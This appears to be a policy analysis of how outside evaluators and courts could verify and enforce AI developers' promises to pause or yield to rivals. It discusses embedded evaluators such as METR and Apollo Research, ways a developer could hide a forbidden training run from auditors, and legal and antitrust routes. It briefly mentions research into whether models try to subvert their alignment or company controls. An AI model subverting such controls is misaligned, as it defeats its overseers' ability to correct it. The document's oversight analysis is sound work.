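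In an earlier review of Anthropic's work, in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. This evidence is useful if the company is candid, but a company that wanted to mislead METR could have left out a document.

An arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 lets outside evaluators inspect its internal systems directly. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of the evaluator METR have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to these systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly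 object to these without revealing the removed text. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, study a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish.

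METR's best-known findings about Anthropic came from another project. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff, from 12 August to 29 October. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

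Through the project's deep access, METR learned of three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's staff were already using unreleased models in their research, and users of the most capable one reported that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence of how fast the company was progressing. They are much better evidence that people were using the model, which an outsider would need to know if Anthropic had promised to hold it back.

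Eleven weeks of access to confidential data was less decisive on how fast Anthropic was progressing. METR's central estimate was that the pace had about doubled, but it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the findings as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. The access did not settle whether the company had met that threshold, which lies well inside METR's range if it is a doubling.

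Readers of the report have even less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

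### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilot agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's controls. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment evaluations, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs.

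These projects are useful, but as Mowshowitz points out, none of them covers whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. METR could see much of one training run without knowing whether OpenAI had stopped another. Amodei had described checking whether a developer keeps such commitments as central to the role of embedded evaluators, and Altman had promised to match him.

| | Promised in September | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
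|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Ongoing | Since October 2026 | Short pilots, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research |
| Internal systems | Like an employee's | Like a risk assessor's, without model architecture, customer data or privileged material | What OpenAI agrees to for each project, without the internal messaging system |
| Talking to staff | Like an employee | Anthropic encourages it | Restricted, and for Apollo Research mainly to staff OpenAI has approved |
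| Publishing | Key findings, without editorial control | No veto by Anthropic, but narrow redactions | Varies by assessor, with redactions of confidential information |
| Checking commitments | Yes | METR may report on company practices | Not part of any of the four projects |

Anthropic has come much closer to its promise than OpenAI, although access that excludes the models' architecture is hard to call employee-like. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would deter most people from reporting a secret training run.

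Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a reasonable case for this, since an employee might be mistaken. As a partial safeguard, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI has declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. Several such refusals would give readers grounds for suspicion, but not for concluding that OpenAI had broken a promise.

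OpenAI says that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. These grounds are sometimes legitimate, but they are broad enough to cover almost anything, and OpenAI decides when they apply.

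Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, says that during his last week at OpenAI he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

### A six-week pause while small experiments continue

In a hypothetical case close to Anthropic's delay, Alder has 100,000 chips of the kind described above. On 15 November it postpones pretraining of its next model for six weeks and says that small experiments will continue. It had planned to use 10^26 operations for the new model, and it defines a small experiment as one that uses at most 1% of that, or 10^24.

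The evaluators need proof that Alder had something to postpone, and an internal schedule or chip reservation from before the announcement could provide it. Without such proof, they can't rule out that Alder presented its ordinary timetable as a sacrifice. Outsiders had no such proof for Anthropic's delay.

The evaluators then have to account for how Alder used its chips. The full run would take up 69% of Alder's capacity for six weeks, so if they could account for 90% of its chip time, they would know it had not secretly completed the run. An experiment just over the limit would need only about 690 chips, or 0.7% of capacity, so to rule one out they would have to account for more than 99.3% of the chip time. A strict limit on small experiments therefore requires much more complete records than a ban on the main run alone.

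The evaluators should also examine the initial weights of the first run after the pause. Random weights would show that Alder is training a new model from scratch, while weights from a December "experiment" would show that it used the pause to train. The evaluators also need to know what Alder did with the chips it freed. Renting them to customers would be consistent with the pause. Using them for more reinforcement learning on its current model might technically comply with the promise, but rivals would have good reason to feel cheated.

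If these checks found nothing suspicious, an outsider could reasonably conclude that Alder had kept its promise, but not that it had lost six weeks of progress. Alder might have found a better training method in its small experiments and made up part of the delay in January. Given how wide METR's range for Anthropic's speed was, no evaluator could have measured a loss of a few weeks with much confidence.

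The evaluators would also have to report quickly. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors give the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But if Alder broke its pause in the second week and had 30 days to respond, its rivals would learn of the breach when the pause was nearly over.

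### Trade secrets, security and intermediaries

Developers have some real reasons to worry about outside access. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. Either would make a pause harder to check. Staff will be less frank with a colleague watching, and if several developers promise to stop together, it helps to have one evaluator who can compare them all.

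Thieves can also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but considered both incidents near misses. Anthropic reduces this risk by having the METR team work on company hardware and keeping the team's work from other METR staff.

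An intermediary can protect secrets by examining everything and publishing very little. Alder's rivals only need to know whether it ran a job above 10^24 operations after 15 November, and they would learn almost nothing about its methods from a "no". METR's report on Anthropic was much harder to publish, because the evidence for why research had accelerated might help others accelerate. Trade secrets are therefore a weaker reason to refuse a check on a pause than to refuse a full assessment of a company's research.

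The drawback is that everyone has to trust the intermediary. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that if evaluators publish only an overall judgment, outsiders cannot tell careful evaluators from those who are too friendly with the company. She also thinks that talk of verification is premature, because companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute. That objection applies less to a pause, since "no run above 10^24 operations" is a precise claim. Her point about trust still applies, but a second team could repeat part of the audit, and both teams could publish their methods without the underlying data.

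Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire is said to have turned down the offer.

### When the developer is unwilling

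Anthropic and OpenAI invited all of these evaluators and agreed the terms with them, so the trials provide little evidence about a company that wants to deceive its evaluators. Such a company could give them generous access to its main data centre and run the forbidden job somewhere outside the agreed scope.

Even when a company cooperates, evaluators can struggle to review all the material. Mother Jones reports that the team investigating the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said that the agents' output often missed key details, was wrong or was overconfident. Checking that a developer has stopped may be harder, because evaluators may not start with a known incident to look for, as this team did.

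A willing developer could test how well its evaluators detect concealed runs. It could ask a few engineers to start a small forbidden run, disguise it as ordinary research and tell nobody else. If the evaluators missed several such runs, their finding no violations during a real pause would be much weaker evidence that the developer had stopped.

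## What courts, regulators and antitrust law would do with such a promise

Evaluators may discover that a developer has broken its promise, but they cannot make it stop. A court might, if someone has the right to sue. No court appears to have ruled on an AI developer's promise to give way to a rival, so lawyers must predict the result from rulings on other kinds of promise. The table lists who could act under American law if a company like Alder refused to stop for Birch.

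| Route | Who could act | What they would have to prove | What they could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Someone who gave something in return, or whom a contract was meant to benefit | Definite terms and a breach | Usually money, occasionally an order |
| Promissory estoppel | Someone who relied on the promise | A clear promise, reasonable reliance and a loss | Often just the loss |
| Charity law | A state attorney general, and some donors | Misuse of charitable assets, or directors who ignored the mission | Orders to the directors, or their removal |
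| Public benefit corporation law | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Directors failed to weigh the public benefit | An order to the board |
| Deceptive practices law | Federal and state regulators, sometimes customers | A misleading statement that mattered to customers | An order to stop, sometimes money |
| Securities law | Investors and the securities regulator | A false statement that mattered to investors | Compensation or penalties |
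| State AI safety laws | The state's attorney general | The developer broke its published framework or lied about it | Fines of up to $1 million or $3 million per violation |

### Promises that nobody paid for

American courts generally enforce a promise as a contract only if the other side gave or promised something in return. Birch gave Alder nothing, so Alder's promise to the public is probably not a contract, however carefully Alder worded it. OpenAI's Charter has the same problem and is worded much more loosely.

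Elon Musk had a much stronger case when he sued OpenAI in 2024 than someone who had only read the Charter online would have, because he had co-founded the organisation and given it about $38 million. He claimed that its leaders had promised him it would remain a nonprofit. At a hearing, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why he had put in tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. His lawyer answered that the relationship with Altman had been "built on trust", according to Fortune (2025). She then ruled that emails between the founders were not an express contract, though Musk could still argue that their conduct had created an implied one (The Volokh Conspiracy quotes the decision in *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims*, 2025).

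Under promissory estoppel, a court may enforce a promise for which nothing was given in exchange if the promisor should have expected people to rely on it, someone did, and it would be unjust not to enforce it. An engineer might say that she took a lower salary at OpenAI because of the stop-and-assist clause. Birch might say that it turned down an investor because it was expecting Alder's staff. Both would need a clear promise, and OpenAI's clause, which says what a "typical triggering condition might be", is not one. Anthropic's old promise to pause was clearer, but the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so it could argue that nobody should have relied on it. Even if the engineer won, the court would probably award her the lost salary rather than stop the training run.

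OpenAI's reference to "case-by-case agreements" also makes its promise harder to enforce, because courts do not usually enforce an agreement to agree later. California's courts will enforce a contract to negotiate in good faith, but in *Copeland v. Baskin Robbins* (2002) an appeal court held that the injured party could recover only what it had spent in reliance on the negotiations. By that standard, a rival with which OpenAI had failed to negotiate in good faith might recover its legal fees for the talks, which would be worth far less than the use of OpenAI's data centres.

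Judges are also reluctant to order unwilling parties to work together, since they would have to supervise the relationship. They are more comfortable forbidding something, so if a court ever enforced the stop-and-assist clause, it would be more likely to order OpenAI to stop than to assist.

### Why patent pledges were easier to enforce

Courts have enforced public promises in at least one commercial field, patent licensing for technical standards. Standards such as Wi-Fi depend on many companies' patents, and once a standard is widely adopted, the owner of an essential patent could demand a very high price for a license. Standards bodies therefore ask patent holders to promise in advance to license such patents on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

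Motorola had made this promise to the bodies responsible for Wi-Fi and for a common video format. In 2010 it asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of each product that used the patents, or $4.50 on a $200 Xbox for the Wi-Fi patents alone. Microsoft sued, and in *Microsoft v. Motorola* a federal judge in Seattle held that Motorola's promises were contracts, which Microsoft could enforce without being a party because they were meant to benefit companies that used the standards. He set the fair rate for the Wi-Fi patents at about 3.5 cents per unit. A jury then awarded Microsoft about $14.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the result in 2015.

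The word "reasonable" is about as vague as "safety-conscious", yet that alone did not defeat Motorola's promise. Because companies license patents all the time, the judge could give the word a meaning by comparing Motorola's price with what others had charged. He would have no such comparison if he had to decide whether an AI developer was careful enough to deserve OpenAI's help.

Motorola had also received something for its promise, since a standards body may leave a technology out of the standard if its owner refuses to license it fairly. It had made the promise to named organisations, and makers of Wi-Fi devices were obvious beneficiaries. Keeping the promise required Motorola only to accept less money, not to leave the business.

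AI developers could copy some of this. They could lodge signed promises with an industry body and state that any other member could enforce them. In return, the body would give developers something valuable, such as a safety certificate that large customers required. This would supply the exchange and the plaintiff that are otherwise missing. A judge would still have to decide what "close to AGI" means, and the case could still be too slow; Microsoft waited almost three years for its verdict.

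### The attorney general as the public's representative

Charity law suits OpenAI's promise better, because it doesn't require anyone to have given something in return. A nonprofit whose beneficiaries are all of humanity still controls the company. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state.

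An attorney general could argue, without having to show that the Charter is a contract, that OpenAI's nonprofit directors owe a duty to the mission, that the Charter states how OpenAI means to carry the mission out, and that directors who race against a careful project that is close to AGI are neglecting that duty. The directors would reply that the mission requires them to use their judgment, and that they honestly thought humanity would be better off with OpenAI in the lead. Courts normally defer to directors who have informed themselves and have no personal stake in the decision, so the attorney general would need evidence that the directors hadn't considered the question seriously or had put money ahead of the mission.

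The attorneys general are elected officials with small staffs, and an AI company may be an important local employer. In the 2025 memorandum discussed below, California's attorney general noted that OpenAI generates thousands of jobs in the state. That does not mean he would be lenient, but an official would need unusual political courage to ask a court to make OpenAI give up the lead to a company in another state, and even more if that company were in another country.

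### Whether the 2025 memorandum binds OpenAI to the Charter

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public benefit as well as profit. The nonprofit kept control. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI that listed conditions before agreeing not to object to the change, and Delaware's attorney general obtained similar conditions.

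Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, welcomed one of the concessions that state attorneys general obtained as a renewal of the stop-and-assist promise. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) says the attorneys general required the new company to "adopt" the Charter, and quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

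The California text is weaker. In paragraph 4, OpenAI agrees that the new company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The only thing OpenAI clearly commits to here is keeping the Charter on its website, which may be why it was still online in June 2026.

California could still argue that OpenAI also represented that it would use the Charter's principles, and that the attorney general relied on this when he let the restructuring go ahead. Delaware has a slightly better argument, because its press release lists "using the principles" among OpenAI's commitments. But a company can use a document's principles without obeying every sentence in it. The memorandum never mentions giving way to a competitor, so the best reading is that it binds OpenAI to publish the Charter and perhaps to take it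 seriously, but probably not to stop for a rival. *Not For Private Gain* concedes that the clause would legally bind the new company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which does not include it.

OpenAI may also be free to edit the Charter. It must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the company's mission, but the list of changes that require notice does not include changes to the Charter. The memorandum refers to the Charter "as published at" a web address, and does not specify whether that means the 2025 text or any later version posted there.

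Other paragraphs may give the promise more force than the one about the Charter. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI justified the stop-and-assist clause as a safety measure, so a decision on whether to apply it should fall under this rule. The directors could then refuse to stop because they doubted the rival's safety, but they could not lawfully refuse because stopping would cost investors hundreds of billions of dollars. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. It is less certain whether the committee can halt training, because OpenAI has not published the document that sets out its full powers.

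The people applying these rules have divided loyalties. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit also held a stake of about 26% in the company. That stake was then worth about $130 billion, and the nonprofit will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed. Letting a rival finish first would certainly be expensive for the nonprofit.

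Only California's attorney general can enforce the California memorandum, which sets no penalty for a breach. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI cannot cancel the memorandum without the attorney general's consent, so it is harder to escape than anything on the company's website. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* notes that both attorneys general have reserved the right to go to court. OpenAI's senior managers must also meet California's officials every quarter, and the officials could use those meetings to ask how the company would decide that a rival had met the trigger.

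### What *Musk v. OpenAI* decided

Musk argued that OpenAI had taken his donations for a nonprofit that would share its technology openly, and had then used them to build a closed, profitable business. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. He did not sue over the stop-and-assist clause, which OpenAI published after it had received most of his money.

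The jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026 after less than two hours. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jurors stopped at the first question on their form, which was whether he had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, a claim to recover a benefit that someone has unfairly kept. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates for the first two counts as August 2021 and August 2022. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it. Musk said he would appeal, and Fortune (2026) reports that the judge thought an appeal would be hard to win.

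So the case did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had made binding promises or broken them. OpenAI's lawyer argued that the result was "not a technical decision", because it showed that Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. That may be a fair account of Musk's motives, but the result was not a finding that OpenAI kept its word.

The judge's earlier rulings are more useful. In January 2026 she refused to dismiss Musk's claims in *Musk v. Altman* before trial. She held that a donor, as well as the attorney general, can sue to enforce a charitable trust, even if the money passed through an intermediary. She also accepted that a broad purpose can be enough to create such a trust, and left the jury to decide whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts. If another judge followed this reasoning, a donor who gave OpenAI money on condition that it honoured the stop-and-assist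 clause could sue to enforce the clause, but one who gave to support its work in general probably could not.

Her ruling makes fraud hard to prove, because a broken promise is fraudulent under California law only if the person who made it did not intend to keep it when making it. Musk had unusually good evidence on this point, because he had obtained private notes by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". Few plaintiffs will find such evidence. It is quite plausible that OpenAI intended to keep the stop-and-assist clause in 2018 and changed its mind as the stakes grew, in which case it committed no fraud.

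The case also shows that courts may be too slow. Musk sued in August 2024, and the verdict came 21 months later, even though the trial was supposed to be expedited. OpenAI's example trigger covers only the next two years. If someone sued the day a rival met it and the case took as long, the verdict would come with about three months left, and an appeal would use those up.

A plaintiff in that position would need a preliminary injunction, an order that freezes the situation until trial. Musk asked for one, but the judge refused because whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up", as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. A claim based on the stop-and-assist clause would be at least as doubtful at that early stage.

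### What directors of a public benefit corporation owe

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity. Its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. Because no nonprofit controls Anthropic, an attorney general cannot supervise it as a charity.

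Members of the public cannot enforce this duty, but Delaware law lets shareholders sue if together they own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's price on 30 November 2026, about 18,800 shares would have been enough, so a few worried employees could probably have qualified. Winning would be much harder, because the law protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A decision to continue because rivals would have carried on anyway easily passes that test.

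The law is more useful to a board that wants to keep its promise. If the directors of an ordinary company stopped training so that a competitor could finish first, their shareholders would have a decent argument that they had given away the business. Anthropic's directors could answer that the law required them to weigh humanity's interests too. Investors were on notice of this when they bought the shares. The law permits the directors to yield but does not require them to.

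### When breaking a promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers. It has long treated privacy policies as promises and acted against companies that secretly broke them. A developer that announced a pause but kept training could face the same charge if the announcement mattered to its customers. Some businesses choose an AI supplier partly for its reputation for safety, but it is less clear that many people would choose a chatbot because its developer had promised to give way to a safer competitor.

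Enforcement is slow, and a first offence may cost the company little. Facebook settled a privacy case with the FTC in 2012 by accepting an order to change its privacy practices. It paid a $5 billion penalty only in 2019, after the FTC accused it of violating that order. Individuals cannot sue under the federal act, although state laws sometimes let customers who have lost money do so. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court allowed a resident to challenge Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. A developer's statements about ethics may therefore fall under consumer law even if they don't describe a product.

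A company can avoid most of this by changing its promise publicly. When Anthropic replaced its pause commitment in February 2026, it published the new text and its reasons, so it would be hard to say that it deceived customers, though they might feel let down. OpenAI has been less open about the stop-and-assist clause, which it left out of its 2026 principles without comment. If OpenAI privately decided never to stop for a rival, the copy of the Charter on its website would start to look misleading.

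Securities law has more force now that Anthropic is listed. Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue over a materially false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover roughly the difference between the offering price and what the shares are worth when they sue. The offering price was $83, so if the shares fell to $60, investors could recover about $23 a share, or up to about $22.5 billion across the $81.3 billion of shares that Anthropic sold. They would recover nothing if they sued while the shares traded above $83, as they did on 30 November. For later statements, such as an announcement of a delay, investors would also have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

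These sums would worry any board, but investors are poorly placed to enforce a promise to yield, because they lose money when the company stops and may well profit if it secretly carries on, at least until somebody finds out. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on aspirations. In 2017 an appeal court rejected a suit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's code of ethics, because such codes describe what a company hopes for. A claim based on "we will put safety first" would probably fail for the same reason, while one based on a false statement that "we have not begun pretraining" would not. The law is therefore good at making Anthropic tell the truth about a delay, but it does not give the company a reason to delay.

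### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, comes closest to making a developer follow its own safety policy. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains models with more than 10^26 operations must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or its compliance. It must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. The act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger to the authorities.

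New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The attorney general also enforces this law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Under these laws a developer must do what its framework says, but it largely decides what to put in it. In California it can change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. If OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a model at the Critical level, carrying on would create a legal problem, but probably not if OpenAI changed the text first. The laws are still progress, because quietly ignoring a policy was not an offence before.

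Developers can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the framework the law requires. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its pause commitments, voluntary. California might still punish a false statement about a pause, because the ban on misleading statements covers how a company manages catastrophic risk in general. Punishing a failure to pause would be harder. The stop-and-assist clause is even further from what these laws cover, since neither requires a framework to discuss giving way to a competitor.

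The fines are tiny compared with the incentives. A $1 million penalty is about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised in its offering, while the trillion-dollar version of the earlier worked example required at least $60 billion. An official finding of a violation would hurt a company's reputation more than the fine would, and might help investors or customers suing over the same facts.

### How a promise to stop can itself break the law

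Keeping such a promise may conflict with antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits businesses from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal in themselves (*per se*) and don't consider evidence that a particular one did no harm. These include agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

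The Justice Department can prosecute the worst antitrust violations as crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. The FTC and state attorneys general can bring civil cases. So can private parties, who can recover three times their losses. A friendly administration therefore cannot guarantee that nobody will sue the developers.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies these rules to the stop-and-assist clause. Section 1 requires an agreement, and if OpenAI only stopped competing, it would be acting alone. But it has also promised to assist the other project and to settle the details in case-by-case agreements, so the other project would have to consent in some way. If the two companies agreed that OpenAI would stop developing and releasing models, a court might see that as an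 agreement to restrict output. Felstead says only that the clause "could" raise antitrust issues, and that the outcome would depend on the facts.

Assisting the competitor might also help OpenAI's defence. An agreement between two competitors merely to make less only creates scarcity. If OpenAI stopped its own training as part of a joint project to which it contributed engineers and computing power, the arrangement would look more like a joint venture. Felstead quotes a judge's view that the rule of reason is the norm when "cooperation contributes to productivity through integration of efforts". A full merger would fall under a different law, the Clayton Act, and the agencies would review it before it went ahead. They would probably be unhappy about two leading developers merging, but the companies would know the agencies' position before they acted.

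Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. Developers that each pause under public pressure have made no agreement, so the separate pauses of 2026 did not carry this risk. A contract to pause together runs a considerable risk of being treated as illegal *per se*. The shared-auditor version still restricts output, although objective tests and an independent auditor might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. A pause that the law requires does not violate antitrust law.

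A chief executive who publicly offers to stop training AI models if rivals do the same could raise antitrust concerns. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, of inviting its main competitor to collude through remarks that its chief executive made on a call with stock analysts. Valassis settled. An offer to stop training has a similar structure, though it is made for a much better reason. The FTC seems unlikely to sue over such a statement alone, but a cautious lawyer might still delete it.

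### Whether safety is a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ethical rule against competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead them to cut corners and make bridges and buildings dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, holding that the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad" and that arguments for an exception should be made to Congress. The engineers lost even though the Court did not treat their rule as a classic *per se* offence.

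AI developers would make nearly the same argument, but about a catastrophe rather than a collapsed bridge. They could try to present safety as a benefit to competition. Felstead points to a 1984 case about televised college football, in which the Supreme Court accepted that competitors in some industries have to agree on certain restraints "if the product is to be available at all". Perhaps nobody could sell AGI safely without some agreement on how fast to build it. Sports teams have to agree on rules in order to play each other, though, while AI developers already release models without agreeing on anything.

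The 1969 case against the carmakers is a closer parallel because it concerned research. The Justice Department accused the four big American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring since the 1950s to hold back devices that reduced exhaust pollution. The companies had described their cooperation as a joint effort to solve the smog problem, and they shared the relevant patents. According to the government, they had also agreed that none would fit the equipment before the others. They settled the same year without admitting wrongdoing and accepted a ban on such agreements.

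No judge ruled on the evidence, so the settlement is not strictly a precedent. The carmakers also allegedly delayed something that protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying something that might endanger it. But both arrangements take the form of an agreement between competitors not to innovate too fast, and an official who distrusts the developers may doubt that theirs is meant to protect the public. That suspicion would be justified if the companies agreed to pause when they were struggling to pay for their next training runs.

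Regulators in other countries may object too. Brazil's competition authority has brought a case against soybean traders over a joint environmental promise. A pause that included Google or a Chinese developer would have to comply with other countries' laws as well as American law.

### Exemptions and official permission

Felstead proposes new legislation and clearer guidance from the agencies. A safe harbour law would list the kinds of cooperation that cannot lead to an antitrust case. A 1993 law already gives joint research ventures some protection. Courts must judge them by the rule of reason, and a venture that has notified the government pays only for actual losses if found liable. This protection would suit joint safety testing, such as the 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own evaluations on each other's public models. It wouldn't help much with a pause, because it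 generally doesn't cover an agreement that a member will stay out of other research. Congress would have to write a new exemption for that kind of agreement.

Guidance from the antitrust agencies would be quicker. Anthropic asked for it in 2024. The FTC and the Justice Department issued general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024, which left companies with less to rely on. The Justice Department can also tell companies in a letter whether it would challenge a specific plan, and in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic it promised to answer such requests within seven days. These letters do not bind states or private plaintiffs.

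A government-sponsored agreement gives stronger protection. Under the Defense Production Act, officials can bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement for national defence, and companies that follow it have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate. A pacing agreement might fit if the government regarded dangerous AI as a matter of national defence. Officials would approve the terms and supervise the meetings, which would make developers less likely to use a pause to protect their profits.

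The White House Accord of September 2026 did not grant an antitrust exemption. The companies had little need for one to sign it, because the controls and audits it covers do not limit anybody's output. They also could not treat the president's approval as permission for a later pause. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had laid down.

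Developers can safely lobby together, because courts protect competitors that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all ask Congress for a compulsory pause, and would break no antitrust law by obeying it. Legislation, which Amodei has called for, may therefore be the legally safest route to a pause that covers the whole industry.

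### Devices that could make a promise binding

A developer that wanted to bind itself could sign a contract with its rival. If Alder and Birch each promised to give way to whichever was ahead when AGI was near, each would have given something in return for the other's promise, and either could sue if the other broke it. They could also agree to let an arbitrator decide within 30 days, which would solve the problem of the 21-month lawsuit. This kind of agreement worries antitrust lawyers, so the companies would want official approval before signing. Even with approval, they could release each other at any time, for example if both came to think they could win. To prevent that, they could give an outside body the right to enforce the contract and require that body's consent to any change.

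A forfeitable bond does not need a rival's signature. Setting aside $60 billion, rather than the original $1 billion, would be a serious burden because Alder would forgo $3 billion a year on the idle money, assuming a 5% return. It could instead pledge to issue new shares to a safety fund if it broke its promise. This would cost nothing until a breach, when existing shareholders would bear the cost. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is a punishment and bears no relation to the expected harm. Alder's shareholders might make that argument after a breach, but a company that had publicly warned of a global catastrophe would struggle to argue that $60 billion exaggerated the damage.

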